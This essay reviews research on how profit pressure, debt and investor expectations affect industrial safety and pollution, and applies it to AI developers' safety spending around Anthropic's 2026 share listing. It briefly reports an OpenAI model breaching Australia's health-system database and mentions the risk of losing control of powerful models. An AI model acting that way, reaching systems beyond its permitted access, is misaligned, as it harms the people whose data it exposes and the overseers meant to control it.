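Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) in the previous year. She used the previous year's margin because a crash could have reduced profit in the year it happened, making low profit look like the cause. She also allowed for the length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign routes, the hazards of flying in Alaska and the general improvement in air safety.

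A rise of 7.6 percentage points in the margin, or one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in the data), was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights. An airline with 500,000 flights a year would have avoided about one accident every eight years. About one accident in eight was fatal.

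The main weakness of Rose's estimate is that it is imprecise, because even thirty years of flying produced few accidents. Her results are compatible with anything from a 15% reduction to no effect. The link between profits and safety was stronger when she compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because some airlines had good managers who produced both.

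Among the smaller airlines in the sample, accidents fell noticeably as profits increased, but profit had no clear effect at the largest. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that the aviation regulator may have watched them more closely.

She found a similar pattern in incidents, which are hazards that don't result in an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. For each extra percentage point of margin, small airlines reported 4% to 8% fewer incidents, while large airlines reported slightly more. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records because a careful airline may report more of its near misses than a careless one.

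### How can researchers separate cause from correlation?

A company that loses money may differ from a profitable one in other ways too. Bad managers can cause both losses and injuries, and a fast-growing company uses up cash while it hires inexperienced factory workers. Economists therefore look for events that gave some companies money, or took it away, for reasons unconnected with safety. They compare the change in safety at those companies with the change at similar, unaffected companies, a method called difference-in-differences.

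Suppose injuries fall from 5 to 4.5 per 100 workers at factories whose owners received a windfall, and from 5 to 4.8 at other factories. Only the extra fall of 0.3 counts as an effect of the windfall, because the first group would probably have improved by 0.2 anyway. The comparison is convincing only if injuries in the two groups followed the same trend before the windfall.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, applied this method to American injury records for 2002 to 2009. Their full sample covers 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 companies. They began with ordinary correlations. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, injuries at the same workplace were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher.

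The results for cash were less clear. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, so cash-rich companies may have been safer for some other reason. This would count against the buffer claim, but the measure of cash may be wrong. Cohn and Wardlaw give "ceq" as the database item they used for cash, but that is the code for shareholders' equity. Unless that is a misprint, they measured equity rather than cash reserves.

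They then studied three outside shocks. The table gives the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation change in yearly cash flow, equal to 14.6% of a company's assets.

| Shock | Workplaces it affected | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax holiday on profits that companies brought home from abroad | Those whose parent company had foreign profits | More cash, 8.7% fewer injuries | Companies with foreign profits may differ in ways the data do not capture |
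| The credit crisis of 2007–08 | Those whose parent company had a lot of debt falling due | Less cash, 11.9% more injuries | Injury trends in the two groups already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | More cash, 8.4% fewer injuries | Only 150 workplaces, owned by 19 companies |

The actual shocks were smaller than the table implies. The tax holiday gave the average affected company only about 28% of the change in cash flow that the table assumes. The measured fall in injuries was about 2.4%, which Cohn and Wardlaw scaled up to match the larger change. When they matched workplaces within the same industry, the result held in one statistical model but was indistinguishable from zero in another.

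Each test is fragile by itself, so the case for a causal effect rests on all three results being in the same direction. Cohn and Wardlaw treat the tests as independent because a company's exposure to one shock was almost unrelated to its exposure to another. In the tax and oil tests, companies with more debt also responded more strongly, as one would expect if a shortage of money was the cause.

Lenders can also put pressure on a company before it runs out of money. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, such as a promise to keep debt below a certain level, and breaking one gives lenders more control over the company. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety for ordinary employees worsened after such violations, and attributes this to the cost-cutting that lenders imposed.

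### Pollution and who pays for it

Employers bear part of the cost of workplace injuries, through lost working time, insurance and higher wages for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies were worth about 6% less when their injury rate was one standard deviation higher. Polluters pass much more of the harm to outsiders, as an AI developer might, so studies of pollution may be a closer guide to AI.

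Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, used three events that made money easier to obtain: the same tax holiday; a rise in the value of companies' property, which let them borrow more against it; and money flowing into mutual funds, which raised the price of shares the funds held and helped the companies that issued them sell new ones. According to their own summary, which uses American data from 1990 to 2014, toxic releases fell by 8% to 18%, or about 14% on average, when finance became easier.

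Xu and Kim also looked at spending, which few studies of safety can do. Companies that were short of money cut their spending on pollution control by 14%, or $7.14 million a year for an average company. Xu and Kim estimate that the public loses $60 for every dollar companies save. They took this ratio from a government study of the Clean Air Act, and it may not hold for the spending that companies chose to cut.

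Their study relies on the same tax holiday as Cohn and Wardlaw's, so if companies with foreign profits were unusual in some way, both results could be wrong for the same reason. Goetz (2018), in *Financial constraints and corporate environmental responsibility*, avoids that problem by using a change in American monetary policy that made it easier for some companies to raise money. Toxic emissions fell at factories whose parent companies benefited more from the change, and those factories were more likely to start projects to reduce pollution.

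Xu and Kim found that companies short of money moved pollution-control spending towards factories in areas that had failed national air-quality standards, where regulators watched closely and penalties were heavy, and cut back elsewhere. Small polluters, which regulators inspect less, responded much more strongly to a shortage of money than large ones.

Easier credit can even make pollution worse if it comes with less reason to prevent pollution. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) studied an American law that reduced lenders' responsibility for cleaning up polluted property they held as security. The law may have made loans easier to get, but borrowers invested less in pollution control and broke environmental rules about 17.5% more often, with stronger effects at companies close to bankruptcy. The risk of having to pay for a clean-up had apparently led lenders to make sure their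 borrowers were careful.

### Does a profit target endanger safety even when money is available?

Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied companies whose profits matched analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share. Managers of these companies are more likely than others to have strained to meet the forecasts. Investors can punish even a tiny miss. Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent.

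Injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that had just met or beaten an earnings forecast than at other companies, in data covering more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports a median of 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at these companies, against 3.69 at the others. After adjusting for other differences, it puts the effect at 5% to 15%. Companies just above the forecast also had more injuries when each employee produced more, or when managers cut discretionary spending such as training and supervision.

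This causal evidence is weaker than the evidence from outside shocks. Companies did not land just above the forecast at random, and those that did may differ from others in ways that also affect injuries. Caskey and Ozel also could not observe safety spending, so they used a broader category of overheads instead. Their interpretation has some support, because the effect was smaller in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raised insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

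UCLA Anderson Review describes a study that found a similar effect, with injury rates 10% higher at companies under attack from short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Another found that toxic releases were 15% higher at companies close to their earnings forecast. But scrutiny from the stock market can also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts, and managers of those companies were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Perhaps managers respond differently to analysts who ask about safety than to a forecast they are about to miss.

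Peter Madsen found a result similar to Caskey and Ozel's in data on 133 American airlines and 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates* reports that accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was close to its target, and that each 10% deviation above or below the target reduced the likelihood by 7%. At that rate, an airline whose profit was 30% below target was about a fifth less likely to have an accident than one exactly on target. The pattern also held for 5,829 less serious incidents. However, Madsen seems to have inferred each target from the airline's recent performance, so he may have misjudged managers' actual targets.

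Madsen's struggling airlines were therefore safer than those that were just managing, whereas Rose found that lower profits meant more accidents. The difference may partly be because Rose fitted a single slope to each group of airlines, which would miss a pattern that rises and then falls. Airlines in trouble may also have more reason to worry about a crash. Research reported by the business school INSEAD compared airlines' purchases and sales of aircraft with their records of accidents that destroyed a plane. Less profitable airlines responded more to their safety goals, which the researchers think is because their survival is more closely tied to safety.

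If pressure from the stock market causes injuries, injury rates should fall when a company leaves the market. Cohn, Wardlaw and Nicole Nestoriak tested this in a 2021 study of private-equity buyouts, in which an investment firm buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money. Injury rates fell by roughly 11% to 15% after buyouts of publicly traded American companies, even though Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier results implied that the extra debt would raise them.

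UCLA Anderson Review suggests that managers no longer had to meet analysts' expectations, and that the new owners wanted a clean safety record to show future buyers. The weakness is that private-equity firms may choose companies they already expect to improve, and better management could then both raise profits and reduce injuries.

### Mines and nuclear plants in good times

When metal prices rise, a mine earns more cash to spend on safety, but it also loses more revenue for every hour it stops work to make repairs or train people. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separated these effects in the American metal mining industry. World metal prices suit this comparison because a single mine has little influence on them. When prices rose, injury rates and breaches of safety rules increased substantially. But shocks that brought in more cash without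 making production more valuable reduced injuries. During a boom, the higher cost of stopping work outweighed this benefit.

High profits can have the opposite effect when an accident would itself stop production, as at a nuclear power station. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with those that stayed with regulated utilities and found that safety improved after the sales, contrary to critics' fears that the new owners would neglect it to save money. Fires, unplanned power changes, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all declined, even though the reactors generated more electricity.

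Hausman (2014) thinks the explanation is that a running reactor was very profitable. Its fuel and other running costs were far below those of competing coal and gas plants, so a long shutdown after a safety incident was extremely expensive. This gave owners a strong reason to maintain the plant well. Utilities whose regulated prices covered their costs had less to lose from a shutdown.

The improvement may have been smaller than she estimated. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the unplanned reactor shutdowns in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019). After correcting what they saw as errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect, which became statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). Even Lei and Tsai's figures show no sign that the fears about the sales came true.

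Hausman stresses that her explanation requires a regulator with the power to shut down an unsafe plant. She also warns that it may not hold for a plant about to close, because its owner has little future profit to protect by making repairs. She could not measure the risk of a catastrophic accident with her data, so she had to assume that reactors with fewer small failures were also less likely to have a disaster.

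### Cost-cutting at BP and Boeing

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in its 2007 final report that cost-cutting and pressure to maintain production had weakened safety at the refinery. BP had ordered a 25% cut in fixed costs in 1999 and sought another 25% cut for 2005, although much of the equipment was in poor condition.

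The refinery had also cut its training staff from 28 to 8, and its owners had passed up chances to connect the vent stack to a flare, which would have burned the escaping vapour safely. Cohn and Wardlaw mention that the Board also criticized a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. BP could easily have afforded the trainers, the flare and the valve, since it made a profit of more than $15 billion in 2004.

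BP's managers had some reason to think the refinery was safe, because its injury rate was low in the year before the explosion. But injury rates mainly reflect accidents such as falls and cuts, and the Board found that these rates had given managers a false picture of the risk of an explosion. This is a problem for much of the research above, which relies on injury rates. It also weakens Hausman's assumption that fewer small failures mean a lower risk of disaster.

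Boeing was mostly trying to save time and protect sales. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. Before both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. In the final report of their investigation, published in September 2020, the majority staff of the US House transportation committee partly blamed pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo and to limit costs and delays.

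Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the 737 MAX without expensive simulator training, because requiring it would have made the plane less attractive to airlines. It had also agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the training proved necessary. Boeing therefore had a commercial reason to treat MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, as a minor change.

Boeing had plenty of money before regulators grounded the 737 MAX. It generated $15.3 billion in operating cash flow in 2018 and spent $9 billion of that on share buybacks. Between 2013 and the second crash in 2019, it spent about $43 billion on buybacks. Critics have argued that this money should have gone into engineering, but it is not clear that a larger budget would have changed the design. The aircraft already had a second sensor that its flight-control software did not use, and a safer design might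 have reduced sales by delaying the launch or requiring more pilot training. The buybacks did reduce the reserves that could have paid for a delay, and Boeing had to borrow heavily after the grounding.

Investigators in both cases started from a disaster and looked for its causes. Many other companies have cut budgets or rushed products without a comparable accident. The cases therefore show that a very profitable company can neglect safety, but not how often this happens or whether a poorer company in the same position would have done worse.

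### How far do these results carry over to AI?

The effects in these studies are small, so researchers needed many accidents to find them. Suppose well-funded AI developers had 10% fewer accidents than poorly funded ones for the same amount of activity. A researcher would need about 2,800 accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Rose had roughly 980, and her main estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. If money halved the accident rate, about 75 accidents would be enough, but a single AI catastrophe could do more harm than all 75 combined.

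Less serious events are more common and might serve as a substitute. OpenAI's reports of unexpected behaviour by its models are somewhat like airlines' incident reports. They have the same drawback, because a developer that searches harder for such behaviour will find and report more of it. Fewer small failures would not necessarily mean a lower risk of catastrophe, either. An AI company could make its models give fewer offensive answers while the risk of losing control of a powerful model grew, much as BP had few injuries before the explosion.

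Managers in older industries also know fairly well which safety measures work. A refinery engineer can explain what a flare does and roughly how much risk it removes. No comparable estimate exists for alignment research. A developer short of money could cut this research without anything visibly getting worse, and a rich one could expand it without becoming much safer. So even if a developer's finances were proven to affect its safety spending, the effect on safety would remain uncertain.

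Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety spending is an easy target for cuts because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to assess. Both problems are worse in AI, where some of the research concerns systems that do not exist yet, so AI safety budgets may be more vulnerable than those in the studies. The effect they found therefore probably runs in the same direction in AI, but its size may differ.

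Weaker regulation might also lead an AI developer to cut safety spending further than a factory owner in the same financial trouble. Xu and Kim found that a shortage of money had more effect where enforcement was weak, and Hausman's explanation depends on a regulator that can close a plant. No American agency licenses frontier AI models or stations inspectors at the companies that build them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at reactors.

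However, Rose found no clear effect of profit on accidents at the largest airlines, and Xu and Kim found that large polluters reacted less to a shortage of money. Frontier AI developers are also very large. But both studies suggest that regulators watched the bigger companies more closely, so size alone may not protect safety at a developer that faces little regulation.

Of these results, the 14% cut in pollution control comes closest to estimating how a shortage of money affects a safety budget. The same proportional cut would reduce Anthropic's safety share of compute from 6% to about 5.2%. Outsiders could not detect that change in the figures companies currently publish, and the training schedule alone could move the share by more.

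The mining study may be the best match for the AI industry in 2026, when developers had record amounts of money and more demand than they could serve. Money from Anthropic's share sale in November resembles the shocks that gave mines extra cash and nothing else, so it should have helped the company's safety work. Growth in demand from paying customers resembles a rise in metal prices, because it makes every hour of computing spent on safety tests more expensive. In the mines, the rise in prices had a larger effect than the extra cash.

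## Do capital spending and investor expectations squeeze safety budgets?

Heavy capital spending can reduce profit even at a company with plenty of cash, because data centres and chips keep costing money for years after they are bought. Microsoft and Meta both cut staff who reviewed products for risks while increasing their AI spending, but neither gave the cost of data centres as the reason. At the standalone labs, there is public evidence of pressure on safety spending, but not of actual cuts. Anthropic has told investors that safety work is costly and that the company must keep releasing models, and OpenAI has had trouble raising money.

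### How does capital spending reduce profit?

Suppose a profitable company buys $100 billion of chips and servers every year and spreads the cost of each batch over five years in its accounts. The annual charge, called depreciation, is $20 billion in the first year, $40 billion in the second, when it covers two batches, and $100 billion by the fifth. If the business earns $160 billion a year before depreciation and the equipment brings in nothing extra, profit falls from $140 billion in the first year to $60 billion in the fifth, even though the company spends the same amount of cash every year. Capital spending reduces cash flow immediately and profit later, so chips that the hyperscalers bought in 2026 may still be reducing their profits in 2030.

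If the company borrows half the cost of each batch at 5% interest and repays no principal, its interest bill reaches $12.5 billion in the fifth year, and profit falls to $47.5 billion. Borrowing also makes the company answerable to outsiders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that even Google, one of the richest companies in the world, plans to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. Managers who need that much from investors have to persuade them that the spending will pay off.

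A company that rents its computing avoids most depreciation and interest, but under a take-or-pay commitment it owes the rent even if customers leave. Managers can't easily reduce depreciation, interest or committed rent at short notice, so they have to find savings elsewhere. If fixed costs make up 80% of a company's spending and managers want to cut the total by 5%, they must cut the rest by 25%. The rest includes wages, outside testing and most safety costs other than computing. A small shortfall in profit can therefore lead to a large cut in the safety budget, even if safety spending didn't cause the shortfall.

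Share prices add pressure of their own, because they depend on profits far in the future. In a simple textbook model:

- Value of the company = next year's payout to shareholders ÷ (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return investors require and g is the yearly rate at which they expect payouts to grow. If r is 10% and g is 8%, the company is worth 50 times next year's payout. If investors lower their growth forecast to 7%, it is worth 33 times the payout, a fall of a third. A safety programme that permanently took 1% of payouts would lower the value by 1%. Managers who watch the share price therefore have much more reason to avoid a delay that makes investors doubt the company's growth than to cut a safety team.

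Investors' valuations of Anthropic changed sharply in the weeks before it listed. *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026, at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. It listed at about $1.5 trillion, or roughly 19 times its annualized October revenue. Days before the listing, Amodei told an event that the best advice he had received was never to let a company be worth more than it really is, as Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Anthropic would have needed less growth to justify a lower price.

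### What would a fall in revenue do to Anthropic's profit?

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The full rent of $9.3 billion a quarter would have taken 55% of that revenue, or 69% if revenue had been a fifth lower.

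Anthropic was already paying part of this rent. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5 billion in the third quarter. Full delivery would therefore add about $4.3 billion a quarter.

The amended prospectus allows an estimate of the effect on profit. In the third quarter, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out pay in shares and some other items, was 15%, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Adjusted costs were therefore 85% of revenue, or $14.4 billion, and the extra rent would raise them to $18.7 billion. By the end of October, revenue had grown to an annual rate of $81 billion, or about $20.3 billion a quarter, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).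 The table, in billions of dollars per quarter, assumes that other costs stay the same even if revenue changes.

| Revenue compared with October's pace | Revenue | Adjusted costs | Adjusted profit | SpaceX rent as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 22.3 | 18.7 | 3.6 | 42% |
| The same | 20.3 | 18.7 | 1.6 | 46% |
| 10% lower | 18.2 | 18.7 | −0.5 | 51% |
| 20% lower | 16.2 | 18.7 | −2.5 | 57% |

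If costs stayed fixed, a fall in revenue of about 8% would wipe out the profit, and a rise of 10% would more than double it. In practice, some costs would fall with revenue, while others would keep rising because Anthropic is still hiring and adding capacity from other suppliers.

Cutting safety research would do little to reduce such a loss. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and 6% of that is $0.6 billion, less than a quarter of the $2.5 billion loss in the last row. The actual saving would be smaller, because the $10 billion includes the cost of serving customers and Anthropic would still owe rent on any chips its safety researchers stopped using. Managers looking for quick savings would have more success cutting salaries and outside contracts.

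Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic could leave one of its SpaceX contracts by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. From December until then, it would owe at most six months' rent, or $18.6 billion. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much harder to escape. In all, Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). That is 87% of a year's revenue at October's pace. Payments under the longer-term contracts in one of the prospectus's tables rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028, according to a chart in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026).

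A lab can protect itself against a fall in revenue by signing shorter computing contracts, but these are more expensive and reduce its margins in the meantime. Anthropic told investors that a main cause of its third-quarter operating loss was $5 billion of computing bought on short-term commitments, at much higher prices than in its multi-year deals. Most of that $5 billion was probably the SpaceX rent, since the amounts are almost identical.

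### How have investors reacted to the hyperscalers' spending?

Investors have punished capital spending mainly when they doubted that it would bring in enough revenue. Meta's shares fell 11% on 30 October 2025, the day after it raised its 2025 capital expenditure forecast to $70 billion to $72 billion and warned that spending would grow notably faster in 2026. Three months later, Meta announced that it would spend much more in 2026, $115 billion to $135 billion, but its shares rose about 10% because it also forecast strong growth in advertising revenue. Microsoft's shares fell about 10% the same day, after it reported record capital expenditure and slightly slower growth in its cloud business.

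The Nasdaq share index fell more than 11% between early October 2026 and the day of Anthropic's listing. Janice Quek, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, attributed recent sell-offs to fear of an AI bubble and doubts about the return on the spending, WGCU reported. But on the day Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of commitments, Amazon's shares rose 4% and Alphabet's 2.1%, according to CNA. Anthropic's commitments are future income for Amazon and Google, so the filing may have reassured investors that customers would pay for the new data centres.

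These share-price movements give managers much more reason to get products running on their new equipment quickly than to save money on safety staff, whose pay is tiny compared with the cost of a data centre. If investors' expectations harm safety at the hyperscalers, they are therefore more likely to do so by shortening tests and bringing releases forward than by shrinking safety budgets. This is a prediction, and the share-price movements don't show that any hyperscaler has shortened a test.

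### Did safety staff lose their jobs?

On 22 October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs in Superintelligence Labs, its AI division. The cuts affected research, product and infrastructure teams but spared the new group building its most advanced models. Alexandr Wang, who led the division, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision. The press did not report how many of the 600, if any, worked on safety. The cuts can't have done much to pay for data centres, because even if each job cost $1 million a year, Meta would have saved $0.6 billion, less than 1% of its capital expenditure that year.

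The New York Times reported that Meta also cut more than 100 people in its risk organization in the same week. They checked new products for privacy problems and compliance with an agreement with American regulators. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told staff that automated checks would replace much of the manual review. Meta was very profitable, but the staff it cut worked on privacy and legal compliance, not on the dangers of advanced AI. The cuts also did not necessarily make the checks worse, since software may handle routine cases as well as people do.

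Microsoft made a cut closer to AI safety in 2023. During a round of 10,000 layoffs, it closed its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply its responsible AI principles, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. The team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganization in October 2022. In a recording of a meeting about that reorganization, a Microsoft vice-president said senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said its overall investment in the field had grown.

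Amazon cut 14,000 office jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, said the first round was about the company's culture and not mainly about money. If each job cost $200,000 a year, the two rounds would save $6 billion a year, under 3% of Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026. No public count shows how many of the 30,000 were safety staff.

None of these companies was short of cash, but cash reserves did not protect the teams at Meta and Microsoft. The recorded reasons for the cuts were speed and automation. Managers rarely tell staff that they are cutting jobs to please shareholders, so their silence is only weak evidence that investors had no influence.

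### Meta's limit on lost advertising revenue

A company can also limit how much revenue protective work may cost it. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta estimated that ads for scams and banned goods brought in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. According to the documents, in early 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. Reuters calculated that this was about $135 million of the $90 billion Meta took in during the first half of the year.

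Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach to fraud. He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements. He said the 0.15% figure came from a document about revenue projections and was not a hard limit. He added that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 18 months.

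If Reuters described the limit correctly, the team could have removed advertisements worth only about 1.5% of the $16 billion in revenue that Meta attributed to scams and banned goods. Even if that estimate was five times too high, the team could have removed less than a tenth of the actual amount. Hiring more people would not have raised that share, because the limit applied to lost revenue, not to the team's own costs.

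Meta's rule concerns advertising, but an AI developer could set a similar limit on the revenue it loses to safety delays and restrictions. If Anthropic capped that loss at 0.15% of revenue, its safety staff could hold back about three hours' worth of sales per quarter. No AI developer is known to have such a rule. Meta's example shows that a company with tens of billions of dollars in the bank might still set one, and that an outsider who looked only at staff numbers or budgets would miss it.

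### What has Anthropic told investors about safety?

Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive use of its products, and therefore revenue. According to Wang and Soni, it described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". That pace makes any delay expensive. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress.

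Anthropic also acknowledges in its prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also notes that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Amodei's essay had already made most of that conditional, so the listing may not have changed the company's position. According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic plans to spend the money from the share sale on computing, infrastructure, hiring and general business needs. The outlet's summary doesn't list safety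 separately, but safety work could still receive some of the money, since it needs both staff and computing.

Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from lawsuits by disappointed investors, so they list everything that could plausibly go wrong. When Anthropic calls safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, it is warning shareholders that the work may reduce profit. A manager could later cite that warning to defend the spending. The warning is not evidence of a cut, and no public document shows that Anthropic has reduced its safety budget to please investors.

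The pressure may grow now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, because the company will have to report its results every quarter and analysts will publish forecasts of them. In the older industries discussed above, injuries were more common at companies that had narrowly met such forecasts.

### Can shareholders overrule the labs' founders?

Shareholders who want higher profits can usually vote out the directors, but Anthropic has made this almost impossible. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one special share, owned by a company that the seven founders set up, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. This lets the founders outvote all other shareholders combined on those matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic intends its trustees to be independent, with no financial stake in the company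 and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Members of the public get one vote per share. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a critical commentary, concludes that these public shareholders have "zero voice" and must trust the founders to do the right thing. Amazon and Google will own a combined 28.4% of the company, in shares that normally carry no votes.

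Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This makes it harder for a shareholder to win a lawsuit over money spent on safety, but it does not require directors to spend any. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so someone harmed by an unsafe model could not use it to demand a larger safety budget. Courts will also accept almost any balancing decision made by informed directors with no personal interest in the matter.

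These arrangements protect the founders' choices, whatever they are. Each founder's remaining stake was worth more than $18 billion at $78 a share, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), so a 10% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $1.8 billion. The trust is a limited check on them. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule it if employees agree, and he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Employees also own shares, but their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

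Founder control does not guarantee caution. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta, so shareholders cannot remove him and could not have forced him to limit the anti-scam team's work. If managers did set such a limit, his control did not prevent it.

OpenAI's rules are stricter on paper. A nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the company, which is also a public benefit corporation. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release.

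Investors can still influence a company they do not control by selling its shares or refusing to buy more. This matters less to Anthropic for now because it has raised about $118 billion before fees, including the sale of another 147 million shares to the underwriters after the listing (Anthropic, 2026). A falling share price would still make it harder to pay staff in shares or raise money again. OpenAI has stronger legal protection for safety decisions, but it needs investors sooner, and a charter cannot oblige them to invest.

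### Why did OpenAI postpone its listing?

OpenAI had planned to list its shares in 2026, but Mascarenhas and Lipschultz write that it does not plan to go public before 2027. Business Today reported that Altman said the company delayed the listing to address safety concerns. It may instead have delayed because it would not have got the price it wanted.

Some evidence supports Altman's account. OpenAI had a series of safety incidents in 2026, and Wang and Soni mention a report that one of its models had breached Australia's health-system database. A company preparing to go public would have to describe such incidents to investors, and might have to correct that description if another occurred. Its managers would also have less time to deal with the problems.

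The timing fits the valuation explanation too. In late September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Later reports describe a $20 billion round that OpenAI has struggled to close, and The Paypers put the target valuation at $1.25 trillion before the new money. Investors were marking down Anthropic over roughly the same period, and OpenAI's operating losses were much larger. Demand for Anthropic's shares was nearly seven times the supply, so investors still wanted shares in AI labs, but they might have offered less for a company that loses $13.5 billion in a quarter.

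Both explanations could be true, since safety incidents can lower a company's value. But two people told Reuters in October that OpenAI was hurrying to secure investor commitments before Anthropic listed. Safety concerns alone would not explain that hurry, so money probably influenced the company's plans. Altman's account would have stronger support if OpenAI named the safety problems it must solve before listing and then waited until it had solved them, even if share prices recovered first.

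The funding round also shows what investors want to hear. According to one of Reuters' sources, OpenAI told them that growth had sped up after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and that annual revenue was running at $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. A long delay to Astra would have weakened OpenAI's case to investors. OpenAI also told them that it had cut the prices of its cheaper models and might cut them again, which could reduce Anthropic's margins as well as its own.

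### Might investors and customers reward safety?

Investors have a reason to want safety spending if an unsafe model costs the developer money. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, expects failures by AI agents to hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. On this view, a shareholder who pushed for a smaller safety team would risk the company's income to save a small part of its costs.

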